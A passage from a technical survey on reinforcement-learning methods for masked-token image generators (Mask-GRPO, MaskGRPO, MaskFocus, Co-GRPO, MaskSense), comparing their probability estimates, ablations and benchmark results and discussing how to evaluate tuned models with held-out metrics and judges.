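| 2 | 0.4 | None | Hidden again |
| 3 | 0.5 | None | Hidden again |
| 4 | 0.1 | One at 0.8, not drawn | Hidden again |

The obvious approach is to multiply the probabilities of all four draws, as for a sentence in a language model, which gives 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.014.

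But the next grid contains only one new token. Many other draws at positions 2, 3 and 4 would have led to the same grid, and its true probability includes them all. At positions 2 and 3, every code has a probability below 0.7, so any draw there would have lost to position 1, and each position contributes a factor of 1. At position 4, the code at 0.8 would have won and the sampler would have kept it instead. The remaining codes there have a total probability of 0.2, so the step has a probability of 0.7 × 1 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.14. In general,

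$$p_\theta(\text{step}) = \prod_{i\in K} p_i \;\times \prod_{i\in H\setminus K}\ \sum_{k:\;p_i^k < m} p_i^k$$

where $H$ is the set of hidden positions, $K$ the positions whose tokens the sampler keeps, $p_i$ the probability of the token drawn at position $i$, $p_i^k$ the probability of codebook entry $k$ there, and $m$ the smallest probability among the kept tokens.

The third answer ignores the discarded draws and multiplies only the probabilities of the kept tokens, which gives 0.7.

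Show-o, which has 1.3 billion parameters, trained poorly with the product over all draws. The gradients suggest this is because most of the update goes to tokens that never reached the picture. Raising the logarithm of a token's probability pushes up its raw score with a strength of 1 minus that probability. If the picture in the example turns out well, the kept token gets a push of 0.3, while the three discarded ones get 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, with the strongest push going to the least likely token.

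The imbalance is larger over a full rollout. With a cosine schedule and 50 rounds, the sampler draws about 32 tokens for every one it keeps, so discarded draws contribute about 97% of the factors in the product.

The exact rule makes no change at positions 2 and 3. At position 4 it lowers the probability of the code at 0.8, which would have changed the outcome if drawn. Luo and colleagues found that both the exact rule and the kept-token rule worked, but the exact rule converged faster. The exact rule is exact only if the sampler ranks draws strictly by probability. Many samplers add some randomness to the ranking, which makes this rule an approximation too.

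### What Mask-GRPO achieved on Show-o

Luo and colleagues used CLIP similarity as the reward and took their prompts from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. They generated six images per prompt, each in 50 rounds. The training set had no GenEval-style prompts, so GenEval was a held-out metric.

| GenEval category | Untuned Show-o | With Mask-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.95 | 0.99 |
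| Two objects | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Counting | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Colours | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Position | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Colour of each object | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Overall | 0.53 | 0.73 |

The size of the gain depends on the baseline, since some other papers give the untuned Show-o an overall score of 0.68. FID, measured on 30,000 images against a standard set of photographs, improved from 9.24 to 8.32. A separate run trained on ImageReward raised that score from 1.02 to 1.23. This shows that the method can raise a different reward, but it doesn't show that people prefer the resulting images.

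The method has several parts besides the step probability, and removing any one of them cost a good deal of the gain:

| Version | GenEval |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.73 |
| 20 rounds in training instead of 50 | 0.66 |
| With a KL penalty | 0.62 |
| Without sample filtering | 0.60 |
| Updates computed on only some of the 50 rounds | 0.56 |
| Untuned Show-o | 0.53 |

When the pictures in a group have nearly equal rewards, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies noise in the CLIP scores. Mask-GRPO uses sample filtering to replace these groups. It keeps a history of the standard deviations and regenerates any group whose standard deviation falls below the 10th percentile of that history.

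Training with 20 rounds instead of 50 cut the computation to between a quarter and a third of the original amount, with the full 50 still used at test time. Computing updates on only some of the rounds, such as the first or last 25, did much worse. The schedule may explain this, because a cosine schedule places only about 29% of the tokens in the first 25 of 50 rounds. If the update scores mainly the tokens kept in each round, training on those rounds gives little direct information about the other 71%.

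The improvement in counting is surprising, because CLIP is poor at counting. Luo and colleagues point out that GRPO needs only relative judgements, so CLIP can help as long as it tends to rank the better picture in a group higher. To test this, they generated ten pictures with the correct number of objects and used CLIP to score each against its own prompt and against prompts asking for half and twice that number. Scores averaged 35.2 for the correct number, 31.0 for half and 31.7 for twice, and the correct prompt scored highest for all ten pictures.

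This evidence is weaker than it looks. Halving or doubling a number is a much larger error than drawing five dogs instead of four. The test also changes the prompt and keeps the picture, whereas GRPO compares different pictures for the same prompt. In Su and colleagues' larger test, CLIP's counting accuracy was only slightly better than chance. A reward that weak can still be useful if its errors are random, because they average out over thousands of groups. But if CLIP consistently gives higher scores to pictures with some irrelevant feature, training will reinforce that feature too.

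### Scoring the finished picture instead of the rollout

Mask-GRPO computes gradients for all 50 rounds of every picture. A method with a nearly identical name, MaskGRPO, avoids this by using only the finished picture. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Consolidating Reinforcement Learning for Multimodal Discrete Diffusion Models*, hide a random share $t$ of its tokens and compute

$$\ell_\theta = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in H}\log p_\theta(y_i\mid\text{visible tokens},c)$$

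where $y_i$ is the token at position $i$ in the finished picture and $H$ is the set of positions they have just hidden. This is the ordinary masked-token training objective with a different weight. They estimate the ratio of new to old probability as

$$\hat\rho = e^{\,\ell_\theta-\ell_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}}$$

and use it in the clipped GRPO objective. Both models get the same partly hidden grid, so only the change in weights can affect the ratio. All the tokens they score appear in the final picture, which avoids the problem of discarded draws. The cost is accuracy, because the estimate replaces the probability of the steps the sampler took with predictions on grids it may never have passed through.

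In the reported setup, each training update hides most of the image's tokens, with the hidden share rising from 82.5% to 100% over the eight updates per batch. When only a few tokens are hidden, their neighbours nearly determine them, so the model's predictions carry little information about what to improve. Allowing shares as low as 40% made the old and new models drift far apart, and training failed. A small clip range also made training on images steadier, whereas 0.2 or more is usual for language.

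The second change is MaskGRPO's "emerge" sampler, which reveals each hidden position independently at random, whereas MaskGIT keeps a fixed number of the most confident tokens. If the schedule lowers the hidden share from $m$ to $m'$, each hidden position stays hidden with probability $m'/m$ and otherwise receives a sampled token.

In the earlier nine-patch kite example, each patch would have a 13% chance of appearing in round one, 42% in round two if still hidden, and 100% in round three. The number of new tokens varies between pictures, and a patch of kite is as likely to appear early as a patch of sky.

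This sampler also simplifies the step probability. It chooses positions independently of the network, so the probability of that choice cancels in the ratio, and the product over kept tokens becomes exact. MaskGRPO nevertheless uses the estimate from finished pictures.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on MMaDA, an 8-billion-parameter masked model that generates both text and images. They generated nine pictures per prompt, each in 12 rounds. Before training, the emerge sampler lowered MMaDA's GenEval score from 0.56 to 0.51 because some objects had deformed edges. After training, the score was 0.84 with the emerge sampler and 0.77 with the MaskGIT sampler, so comparing the samplers only on the untuned model would have favoured the wrong one.

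| Model | GenEval | DPG-Bench | DeQA | ImageReward | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMaDA | 0.56 | 0.71 | 3.99 | 0.93 | 8.81 |
| With MaskGRPO | 0.80 | 0.75 | 4.10 | 1.18 | 9.40 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then MaskGRPO | 0.84 | 0.82 | 4.18 | 1.30 | 9.63 |

DPG-Bench measures how well images follow long, detailed prompts. UniGRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that MMaDA's developers had used, reached 0.63 on GenEval. The supervised stage used training data distilled from GPT-4o, a stronger model. The results do not include a model with supervised fine-tuning alone, so it is unclear how much of the last row's gain that stage would have produced by itself. HPSv3 was also the main reward in some experiments, so its rise is less informative than a gain on a held-out metric.

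### Choosing which rounds to train on

MaskGRPO uses the same range of masking ratios for every prompt. *MaskFocus* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead selects the generation rounds that changed each image most. It uses Meissonic, an open masked-token generator that makes 1,024-by-1,024-pixel images.

The network predicts every hidden token in each round, so there is always a complete guess at the picture. Zhang and colleagues turn each guess into an embedding, a vector that summarises its content, and measure its cosine similarity $S_t$ to the embedding of the finished picture. The value of a round is the change in similarity,

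$$V_t = |S_{t+1}-S_t|$$

If the similarity goes from 0.50 to 0.70 in one round and to 0.75 in the next, the two rounds have values of 0.20 and 0.05. MaskFocus trains on the six rounds out of 64 with the highest values. Most of the layout appears in about the first 25 rounds, and the later ones mainly refine details.

For each selected round, MaskFocus counts how many tokens were still hidden, hides that many at random in the finished picture, and scores the network's predictions for all of them. The method that failed on Show-o instead multiplied the probabilities of every token drawn in a round, including those the sampler threw away. Scoring all the hidden tokens lets each training step cover most of the picture, which may be why six rounds are enough for MaskFocus when half the rounds were too few for Mask-GRPO.

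Masking the same positions as in the original rollout worked less well than masking random ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors in the probability estimate, which made the KL penalty very large.

To add variety when sampling, they also rank the pictures in a group by entropy before each round. Entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the codebook. They use the ordinary sampler for the higher-entropy half and a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, for the lower-entropy half, where the network's choices are nearly fixed. Applying the higher temperature to every picture made training unstable.

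The full method reached 0.76 on GenEval. Replacing the chosen rounds with random ones from the first 40% lowered the score to 0.72 and led to over-optimisation late in training. Using only the ordinary sampler gave 0.74.

### Training the schedule along with the model

Most of these methods leave the sampling schedule as the developers set it. A masked-token sampler has several settings that can change from round to round: the share of tokens to hide again, the temperature for drawing tokens, the temperature for choosing which to hide, and the guidance scale. Changing these settings can affect scores a great deal without training. When Zhou, Ni and colleagues (*Co-GRPO*, 2025) raised the exponent in the cosine schedule from 1 to 1.5 and kept Meissonic's weights fixed, the ImageReward score rose from 0.660 to 0.872 with 16 rounds and from 0.918 to 0.957 with 48.

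Co-GRPO treats these settings as part of each step. A small network takes the prompt and the current grid and outputs an average value for each setting. The sampler draws the actual values from a Gaussian around those averages, which makes their probability easy to calculate. The probability of the whole step is the probability of the settings times the probability of the kept tokens under those settings, so the ratio of new to old probabilities splits into one factor for the small network and one for the generator.

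Training alternates between the two networks, which gave an ImageReward score of 1.122, compared with 1.031 for updating both at once. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower score to the imbalance between a very large network and a tiny one that strongly affects the images.

They trained on ImageReward and HPS v2 with equal weight, using 48 rounds and no KL penalty, and added the settings one at a time:

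| What training could change | ImageReward | HPS v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untuned Meissonic) | 0.942 | 28.83 |
| The generator's weights only | 1.014 | 28.86 |
| Also the share hidden | 1.037 | 28.93 |
| Also the temperature for hiding | 1.070 | 29.09 |
| Also the temperature for drawing | 1.102 | 29.21 |
| Also the guidance scale | 1.122 | 29.37 |

The second row shows plain GRPO. The paper's introduction instead gives the untuned model's scores as the plain GRPO baseline, which overstates Co-GRPO's advantage. On ImageReward, the correct difference is 0.108, not 0.180.

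Training the weights alone produced less than half of the ImageReward gain and almost none of the HPS gain. The table has no version that trains only the schedule, so it does not show whether the weights needed to change. That version would be a useful baseline, because training a schedule takes much less compute than training a generator, and changing the guidance scale can raise reward-model scores without improving the images.

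There is some evidence of a wider improvement. Zhou and colleagues did not train on GenEval or DPG-Bench, yet the tuned model scored 0.55 on GenEval, where untuned Meissonic had scored 0.47, and gained about 5.5 points on DPG-Bench, where the untuned score was 64.57.

Co-GRPO helps most when the sampler has few rounds. With eight rounds, it raised the ImageReward score from 0.133 to 0.874. With 16, the tuned model scored 1.053, higher than the untuned model with 48. Co-GRPO trained the schedule only for 48 rounds and interpolated it for other lengths.

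### Why confident sampling leaves little variety

GRPO learns from differences within a group of samples. The MaskGIT sampler tends to reduce these differences because its most confident predictions are usually patches of plain background. Shao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call this the "visual exploration trap" in *MaskSense*.

In the kite example, the sampler kept a patch of blue sky first. On Meissonic, Shao and colleagues found that the sampler fixed almost none of the main subject's tokens until about round 20 of 64, even though the network's predictions for those positions were still spread over many codes. By then much of the background was in place, which limited the subject's possible shapes and positions. Pictures in the same group could therefore turn out alike, with rewards too similar for GRPO to learn much from them.

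MaskGRPO's emerge sampler does not use confidence when choosing positions, so Shao and colleagues are not quite right that earlier methods all kept confidence-based sampling. But that sampler treats subject and background alike, while MaskSense is designed to favour the subject in early rounds.

To find the subject, MaskSense uses the generator's cross-attention. It averages each word's attention over all positions, picks the words with the highest averages, and combines their attention maps. The result is a score $s_i$ between 0 and 1 for each position. The sampler then ranks its draws by

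$$\hat p_i = (1-\lambda)\,p_i + \lambda\,\Gamma\,s_i, \qquad \Gamma = \max\!\Big(0,\;1-\frac{u}{\tau}\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the usual confidence and $u$ is the fraction of rounds completed. Both $\lambda$ and $\tau$ are 0.5, so the effect of the map fades to zero halfway through. The network still draws the tokens as before, and the new score affects only which of them the sampler keeps.

Suppose a sky patch has a confidence of 0.9 and a map score of 0.1, while a kite patch has 0.4 and 0.9. In the first round, the sky patch scores 0.50 and the kite patch 0.65, so the sampler ranks the kite first. A quarter of the way through, with the same confidences and map, the sky patch would score 0.475 and the kite patch 0.425, so the sky would rank first.

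Each group has eight pictures. Four use this sampler and four use the ordinary one, which gives a mix of unusual and conventional attempts.

GRPO might simply learn which sampler made each picture. If one sampler scores higher on average, even its below-average pictures can get positive advantages. Shao and colleagues tested this by computing advantages separately for each sampler's half of the group, which removes the average difference.

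| Pictures in the group | How training computes advantages | HPS |
|---|---|---|
| All from the ordinary sampler | Over the whole group | 35.64 |
| Half from each sampler | Separately for each half | 36.08 |
| Half from each sampler | Over the whole group | 36.39 |

More than half of the gain remained after removing the difference between samplers, but the choice of sampler strongly influenced the advantages. Over 300 prompts, about 73% of the subject-first images scored above the group average, while about 74% of the ordinary ones scored below it.

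All evaluations use the ordinary sampler, so any gain comes from the weights. Co-GRPO, by contrast, needs its learned schedule when generating images.

### Entropy anchors and random remasking

MaskSense also trains on only six of the 64 rounds, but chooses them by entropy rather than by changes in the image embedding. It computes the average entropy $H_t$ of the network's predictions over the whole group at every round, then picks the six rounds with the largest changes,

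$$\Delta H_t = |H_{t+1}-H_t|$$

which Shao and colleagues call anchors. The idea is that a sudden change in entropy marks a decision with large effects on the rest of the picture. For some prompts these rounds were spread over the first 30, and for others they fell within the first ten.

Simpler rules for choosing rounds worked less well. When training used random rounds from the first 10% or 20%, the reward rose quickly, but training then collapsed. MaskFocus's rule based on image similarity became less stable late in training. The number of anchors mattered less. HPS scores were 35.79 with four anchors, 36.39 with six and 36.18 with eight.

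At each anchor, MaskSense uses the same random remasking as MaskFocus. If 600 tokens were hidden in that round, it hides 600 random tokens in the finished picture and trains on the predictions for those positions. Different random choices give the model several versions of the same problem, so it cannot overfit to one masking pattern.

Shao and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the positions. Replaying the positions from the rollout made training collapse early. Choosing them by entropy or by attention to the subject worked, but random choice was the most stable and converged best. This agrees with the MaskFocus result, although neither paper fully explains why the more faithful replay does worse. One possible reason is that the positions left at a given round are the ones the network found hardest and can lie together in one part of the picture, so predicting all their final tokens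 at once is difficult and noisy.

### Results on Meissonic

Most of these methods have results on Meissonic, which allows a closer comparison. For the GenEval column below, MaskSense trained on the GenEval reward and evaluated on other prompts of the same type. For the other columns, training used HPS v2. The last three columns are held-out metrics on DrawBench prompts.

| Method | GenEval | HPS v2 | DeQA | PickScore | ImageReward |
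|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Meissonic | 0.54 | 28.89 | 4.00 | 21.63 | 0.39 |
| Plain GRPO | 0.72 | 32.31 | 4.15 | 21.96 | 0.93 |
| MaskGRPO | 0.73 | 35.48 | 4.35 | 22.34 | 1.06 |
| MaskFocus | 0.76 | 35.52 | 4.39 | 22.39 | 1.09 |
| MaskSense | 0.86 | 36.39 | 4.42 | 22.54 | 1.13 |

MaskSense scores highest on every measure, but its lead over MaskFocus on GenEval may partly reflect a difference in training rewards. The MaskGRPO and MaskFocus scores come from the MaskFocus paper, where the training reward combined CLIP similarity and GenEval. Training on GenEval alone gives a method an advantage on that benchmark.

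MaskFocus and MaskSense also used a guidance scale of 5, while Meissonic's default is 9. The untuned model's GenEval scores match those Luo and colleagues took from earlier publications in every category, so they probably did not come from a new run at the lower scale.

Comparisons within the MaskSense study are cleaner:

| Version | GenEval | HPS v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 0.72 | 32.31 |
| New sampling only | 0.79 | 32.62 |
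| Entropy anchors only | 0.81 | 35.64 |
| Both | 0.86 | 36.39 |

Sampling the subject earlier clearly improved GenEval scores but had little effect on HPS by itself. Most of the HPS gain came with the change in how training chose and scored rounds. MaskGRPO, MaskFocus and MaskSense all score randomly remasked copies of finished pictures, and all exceeded 35 on HPS. This suggests that the scoring method matters more for general appeal than the lack of variety on which MaskSense bases its main argument.

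It is unclear how well plain GRPO works. It raised HPS v2 by 3.42 points in this study but by only 0.03 in the Co-GRPO paper. The two studies used different rewards, test prompts and guidance scales, so each result could be fair for its settings. A large gain over plain GRPO can come from a good new method or a poorly tuned baseline.

MaskSense's largest GenEval gain was in position, where the score rose from 0.10 to 0.86. Position prompts also made up the largest share of its training mix, at 7 of every 16. When Qwen-VL-Plus, a vision-language model, judged pictures made from position prompts, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.96. This gain was smaller because Qwen-VL-Plus accepted many of the untuned model's pictures that GenEval's object detector had rejected. Qwen-VL-Plus gave overall scores of 0.70 for the untuned model, 0.86 for plain GRPO and 0.92 for MaskSense.

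Shao and colleagues also asked people to compare pictures made from HPS prompts, in random order. Each row covers 400 comparisons.

| Compared with MaskSense | Question | Preferred MaskSense | Preferred the other model | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Meissonic | Aesthetics | 87% | 7% | 6% |
| Untuned Meissonic | Match to the prompt | 23% | 6% | 71% |
| Plain GRPO | Aesthetics | 54% | 21% | 25% |
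| Plain GRPO | Match to the prompt | 15% | 8% | 77% |

The study gives good evidence that people found the tuned pictures more attractive. Most comparisons on meaning were ties, so a rise in a preference score here mainly reflects appearance. The study did not compare MaskSense with MaskGRPO or MaskFocus, and MaskSense's lead of 0.9 HPS points over them is too small to assume that people would notice it.

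MaskSense also worked on Show-o, with smaller gains. After 2,000 training steps, it raised the HPS score from 26.54 to 30.09, while Mask-GRPO raised it to 29.81. Training took 114 GPU-hours with MaskSense and 111 with Mask-GRPO.

### Practical settings

| Method | Generator | Rounds | What each update scores | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask-GRPO | Show-o | 50 | The steps the sampler took | None |
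| MaskGRPO | MMaDA | 12 | The finished picture with 82.5% to 100% of it hidden | Yes |
| Co-GRPO | Meissonic | 48 | Kept tokens, or the schedule settings | None |
| MaskFocus | Meissonic | 64 | The finished picture, hidden as much as at six chosen rounds | Yes |
| MaskSense | Meissonic | 64 | The finished picture, hidden as much as at six entropy anchors | 0.01 |

Scoring six rounds instead of all 64 cuts the passes that need gradients by about 91%. Generating the images still takes 64 rounds, with two network passes each if the sampler uses guidance, so sampling then takes most of the compute. The obvious next step is to use fewer rounds during training. Mask-GRPO's GenEval score fell by 0.07 when the number of rounds was cut from 50 to 20, while MaskGRPO trained successfully with 12.

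It is less clear whether to use a KL penalty. Luo and colleagues suggest that the penalty limits small models such as Show-o, since Flow-GRPO benefited from one on the larger Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. But MaskSense did well with a small penalty on Meissonic, which has about 1 billion parameters, fewer than Show-o. The weight of the penalty and how each method estimates probabilities may matter as much as model size.

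Removing the penalty also makes training more sensitive to the learning rate. Mask-GRPO trained at $5\times10^{-6}$ with the penalty but collapsed at that rate without it, and the highest safe rate without it was $3\times10^{-6}$. MaskSense used $2\times10^{-6}$. A developer who drops the penalty should try a lower rate first and check the variety of the images as well as the reward.

### Training on preference pairs

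DPO can work for masked-token generators too. The main difficulty is again the probability of a picture, and the remasking estimate offers a way round it. Using the same random mask for the tuned and reference models, a developer could replace the squared errors in Diffusion-DPO with the masked-token scores $\ell$:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[(\ell_\theta^w-\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}^w)-(\ell_\theta^l-\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}^l)\big]\Big)$$

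This would raise the probability of the winner's hidden tokens and lower that of the loser's. It is based on the approximation in MaskGRPO and has not been tested as a recipe, so the mask share and $\beta$ would need tuning.

At least one published study has applied DPO to this kind of generator. In early 2025, Guo and colleagues used it to tune Show-o and introduced PARM, a reward model that evaluates partly finished pictures. Zhang and colleagues list Show-o with PARM at 0.69 on GenEval, compared with 0.68 for the untuned model and 0.73 for Mask-GRPO. The 0.69 does not isolate the effect of training on pairs, so it is poor evidence for or against DPO. The earlier work on Muse and StyleDrop did not train on rejected pictures.

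Training on stored preference pairs would avoid most of the computation of reinforcement learning, because it needs no sampling, and generating one Meissonic picture with guidance takes 128 network passes. But pictures made by other generators must first pass through the tokeniser, which may blur fine details such as fingers or small text. If the winner and loser differ mainly in those details, the reason people preferred one may be lost in tokenisation. Pairs from the generator's own output avoid this problem, and the best and worst pictures in a GRPO group could form such a pair, as in Liu and colleagues' test with Flow-GRPO.

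## Measure the result

The gains in the previous sections were measured with different prompts, sampler settings and judges, and changing any of these can move a score as much as the tuning does. Anyone testing a tuned model should fix all three before generating test images.

### A test procedure

1. Use prompts that did not appear in training. Split the data by prompt rather than by preference pair, since a popular prompt can occur in many pairs. At least one prompt set should come from a source unrelated to the training data.
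2. Generate images from the base model, the supervised baseline and the tuned model with the same starting noise, number of steps, resolution and guidance scale, and make at least four images per prompt. Repeat the test at two or three guidance scales, because a shared scale can suit one model better than another.
3. Report the training reward separately. A rise shows that the optimisation worked, but it is weak evidence that the pictures improved.
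4. Add several held-out metrics whose training data and starting networks differ from those of the reward model.
5. Measure how much the images for a single prompt differ from each other.
6. Have people compare images without knowing which model made them, in random left-right order, and let them declare a tie.

The automatic tests in the ToPO study follow several of these steps. Xu and colleagues published the settings for each benchmark and used them for every method. On Pick-a-Pic, each model made one image for each of 500 prompts from the same seed, in 30 steps at a guidance scale of 7.5. On GenEval, each model made four images per prompt, in 50 steps at a scale of 9. Xu and colleagues used only one scale per benchmark, so the untuned models might have done better at another.

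Test prompts that a model hasn't seen can still closely resemble its training prompts. Shao and colleagues trained MaskSense for GenEval on 50,000 prompts built with the benchmark's scripts, then tested it on the 553 official prompts. Mask-GRPO was trained without such prompts, so its GenEval score is better evidence that the improvement carries over to other tasks.

### Noise from seeds and prompts

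*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), a paper on self-improving image generators, estimated how much a model's score varies by chance. With one image per prompt, the standard deviation of the paper's main score was about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 for FLUX.2-klein. Using four images per prompt halved both standard deviations.

If two FLUX.2-klein checkpoints have independent noise of this size, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation √2 times as large. A gap would have to exceed about 6.7 points to stand out from chance with one image per prompt, and 3.3 points with four. Using the same seeds for both models reduces the noise in the difference if the models still turn the same seed into similar pictures.

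The choice of prompts can matter more. In Xu and colleagues' three paired training runs on Stable Diffusion XL, ToPO's average ImageReward lead over Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic prompts was 0.098, with a standard deviation of 0.020 between runs, which looks solid. Their results for single models on three prompt sets are less clear:

| Prompt set | ImageReward, Diffusion-DPO | ImageReward, ToPO | HPS v2, Diffusion-DPO | HPS v2, ToPO |
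|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic (500 prompts) | 0.934 | 1.032 | 0.3005 | 0.3140 |
| PartiPrompts (1,632) | 1.096 | 1.064 | 0.2938 | 0.2954 |
| HPD v2 (3,200) | 1.122 | 1.123 | 0.3049 | 0.3063 |

ToPO lost its ImageReward lead on PartiPrompts and tied on HPD v2, and its HPS v2 lead shrank by almost 90% on both prompt sets. Both methods trained on Pick-a-Pic, so familiarity with its prompts does not by itself explain why only ToPO did so much better on them. Comparing methods therefore requires more than one prompt set, even with repeated training runs.

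The same name can also refer to different prompt sets or scorer versions. The HPD v2 test has 3,200 prompts in some papers, while Shao and colleagues used 400. The "HPSv2" column in the ToPO paper uses the scorer's v2.1 weights. DrawBench has only 200 prompts in 11 categories, or about 18 per category, which is too few for firm claims about any one category. It supplies only prompts, so its results depend on which scorers a study uses.

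### What each instrument measures

| Instrument | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model win rate | How often the tuned model's image gets the higher score | The size of the difference, and faults the scorer ignores |
| FID | How close a large set of images is to a reference set | Whether each image matches its prompt |
| Diversity score | How far apart images for one prompt are | Whether the differences are good ones |
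| GenEval | Objects, counts, colours and positions | Appearance, and anything the detector misreads |
| Vision-language judge | Answers to specific questions about the image | Much of what makes people prefer one image |
| Public arena | People's choices on prompts they wrote | The reasons for a choice, and models nobody has entered |

**Reward-model win rates.** A few extreme images can shift an average score, so Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, treat win rates as the more robust measure. They compared several tuned versions of Stable Diffusion XL with the untuned model, using six automatic scorers. Two of them show how much the choice of scorer matters. The table gives win rates on 424 Pick-a-Pic test prompts for Diffusion-DPO and for SPO, which trains extra reward models during preference tuning:

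| Method | HPSv3 | PickScore | HPS v2 | ImageReward | Aesthetic predictor | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 67.9% | 71.7% | 77.6% | 65.8% | 53.3% | 61.6% |
| SPO | 96.0% | 89.4% | 83.0% | 78.8% | 81.8% | 33.3% |

Five of the six scorers favour SPO, but CLIP scored the untuned model's image higher two times in three. SPO's images may therefore be more attractive but less faithful to the prompt. SPO leads by 76.9% to 65.2% when averaged over all six scorers and two prompt sets, which hides its weak CLIP result. Diffusion-DPO's 53.3% on the aesthetic predictor could be due to chance, which can shift a rate by almost five points with 424 prompts.

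Agreement between scorers is also weaker evidence when they are built on the same network, as PickScore and HPS v2 are on CLIP. ImageReward is a better second check on a model tuned with PickScore because it is built on a different network and, according to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), gives more weight to how well the image matches the text.

**FID and diversity.** FID can show that tuning has made a generator's images less like ordinary pictures. Luo and colleagues measured it against a standard set of photographs, which is a poor target for a model that people want for illustrations. FID also combines changes in quality and variety into a single number.

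A separate diversity score is easy to compute. Jiang and colleagues use the average distance between the CLIP vectors of generated images. For $m$ images of one prompt, with vectors $e_1,\dots,e_m$, a simple version is

$$D = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\big)$$

If three images have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their diversity is 0.2. If tuning raises all three similarities to 0.95, diversity falls to 0.05. Tests with one image per prompt cannot detect this loss. Comparing images for different prompts would mostly miss it too, because a castle and a dog look different whatever the model does.

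Jiang and colleagues plotted reward against FID and diversity while varying the strength of their method, which uses a tuned model to guide the base model during sampling. Reward scores rose up to a strength of about 6 and then fell, while the pictures became less natural. Such a curve is more informative than a single point because the base model may reach the same reward and diversity at another guidance scale. If it does, the tuning has added nothing on those two measures.

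**Arenas.** A public arena turns users' blind votes, often on prompts they wrote themselves, into a rating for each model. On the Elo scale, a lead of 50 points means an expected win rate of 57%, and 100 points means 64%. Arenas give direct evidence of current taste, but each hosted model runs with settings its provider chose, so they are best for comparing finished products. Measuring the effect of one training method requires comparing models that differ only in that training.

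### How well automatic judges still agree with people

Object detectors have become less reliable for scoring generated images. *EPIC* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to recheck 227 images that GenEval's detector had rejected, and GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of them (84%). The disagreements covered colour, counting and position. The paper calls GenEval saturated and uses its 2025 successor, GenEval 2, instead. However, GPT-5.5 did not recheck images the detector had accepted, and no people judged the disputed ones.

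Other automatic measures also have faults. *DynEval* (2026) shows cases where DPG-Bench and TIFA, which rely on questions about the image, gave scores that did not match its content. It also shows that EvalMuse, a scorer trained on human ratings, had trouble with negation and counting. The paper uses these examples to promote its own scorer, so they do not show how common the faults are.

Vision-language judges agree with people more closely on factual questions. *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark of difficult prompts, had three people answer each of 365 questions about generated images, and the automatic result matched their majority answer 95.3% of the time. On 117 questions that required evidence, the judge matched people only 68.4% of the time when it answered directly, but 91.5% when it had to ground its answers in evidence. The three models tested as judges agreed with each other on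 more than 96% of questions, but the comparison with people is more useful because models can make the same mistakes.

Two other benchmarks reached similar conclusions. In *GenExam* (2025), five experts scored 250 images made for exam-style prompts from several academic subjects. GPT-5's scores correlated strongly with theirs, but CLIP scores did not reflect whether the images were correct. *GenPuzzle* (2026) concludes that a vision-language judge can be used to estimate a model's average score, but that people should still review ambiguous images.

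Vision-language judges agree with people much less often about which of two pictures is better. *Generation Navigator* (2026) used a judge that combined visual quality and prompt match into one score, and counted any gap below 0.3 as a tie. The judge agreed with people on about 70.3% of the remaining pairs. Such judges are therefore good for checking whether a picture shows five dogs, but much weaker at predicting which picture people will prefer.

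### One test, two judges

The size of MaskSense's improvement on GenEval depends on whether the images are scored by the official detector, which also supplied the training reward, or by Qwen-VL-Plus.

| Model | Detector | Qwen-VL-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned Meissonic | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Plain GRPO | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| MaskSense | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Gain from MaskSense over the untuned model | 0.32 | 0.22 |

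The lead over plain GRPO shrinks even more, from 0.14 to 0.06. This is partly because Qwen-VL-Plus gave the untuned model a higher score, which left less room for improvement. The two judges' results are more consistent when measured by failure rate, which MaskSense cut by 70% according to the detector (from 46% to 14%) and by 73% according to Qwen-VL-Plus (from 30% to 8%).

The two judges differ most on position, where the untuned model scored 0.10 with the detector and 0.64 with Qwen-VL-Plus, and next most on the colour of each object (0.22 and 0.59). The detector may be too strict, as the GPT-5.5 check suggests, or Qwen-VL-Plus may be too lenient. The images may also have differed, since the detector score for the untuned model seems to come from an earlier publication, while Qwen-VL-Plus needed actual images. Running the detector on those images would show how much of the gap comes from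 the images. A person could then check about 50 position images to see which judge is more accurate, since the sampling error would be at most 14 points, far less than the 54-point gap.

The detector's overall score is the plain mean of GenEval's six category scores, but the published overall scores from Qwen-VL-Plus do not match that mean. They are 0.70 for the untuned model and 0.92 for MaskSense, whereas averaging the six categories gives 0.75 and 0.935. This reduces the gain from 0.22 to 0.19.

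### Two baselines for one model

Luo and colleagues list the untuned Show-o at 0.53 on GenEval. The MaskSense paper lists it at 0.68, a figure taken from the MaskFocus paper. Mask-GRPO's score of 0.73 is therefore an improvement of either 0.20 or 0.05.

| GenEval category | Show-o in the Mask-GRPO paper | Show-o in the MaskSense paper |
|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Two objects | 0.52 | 0.80 |
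| Counting | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Colours | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Position | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Colour of each object | 0.28 | 0.50 |

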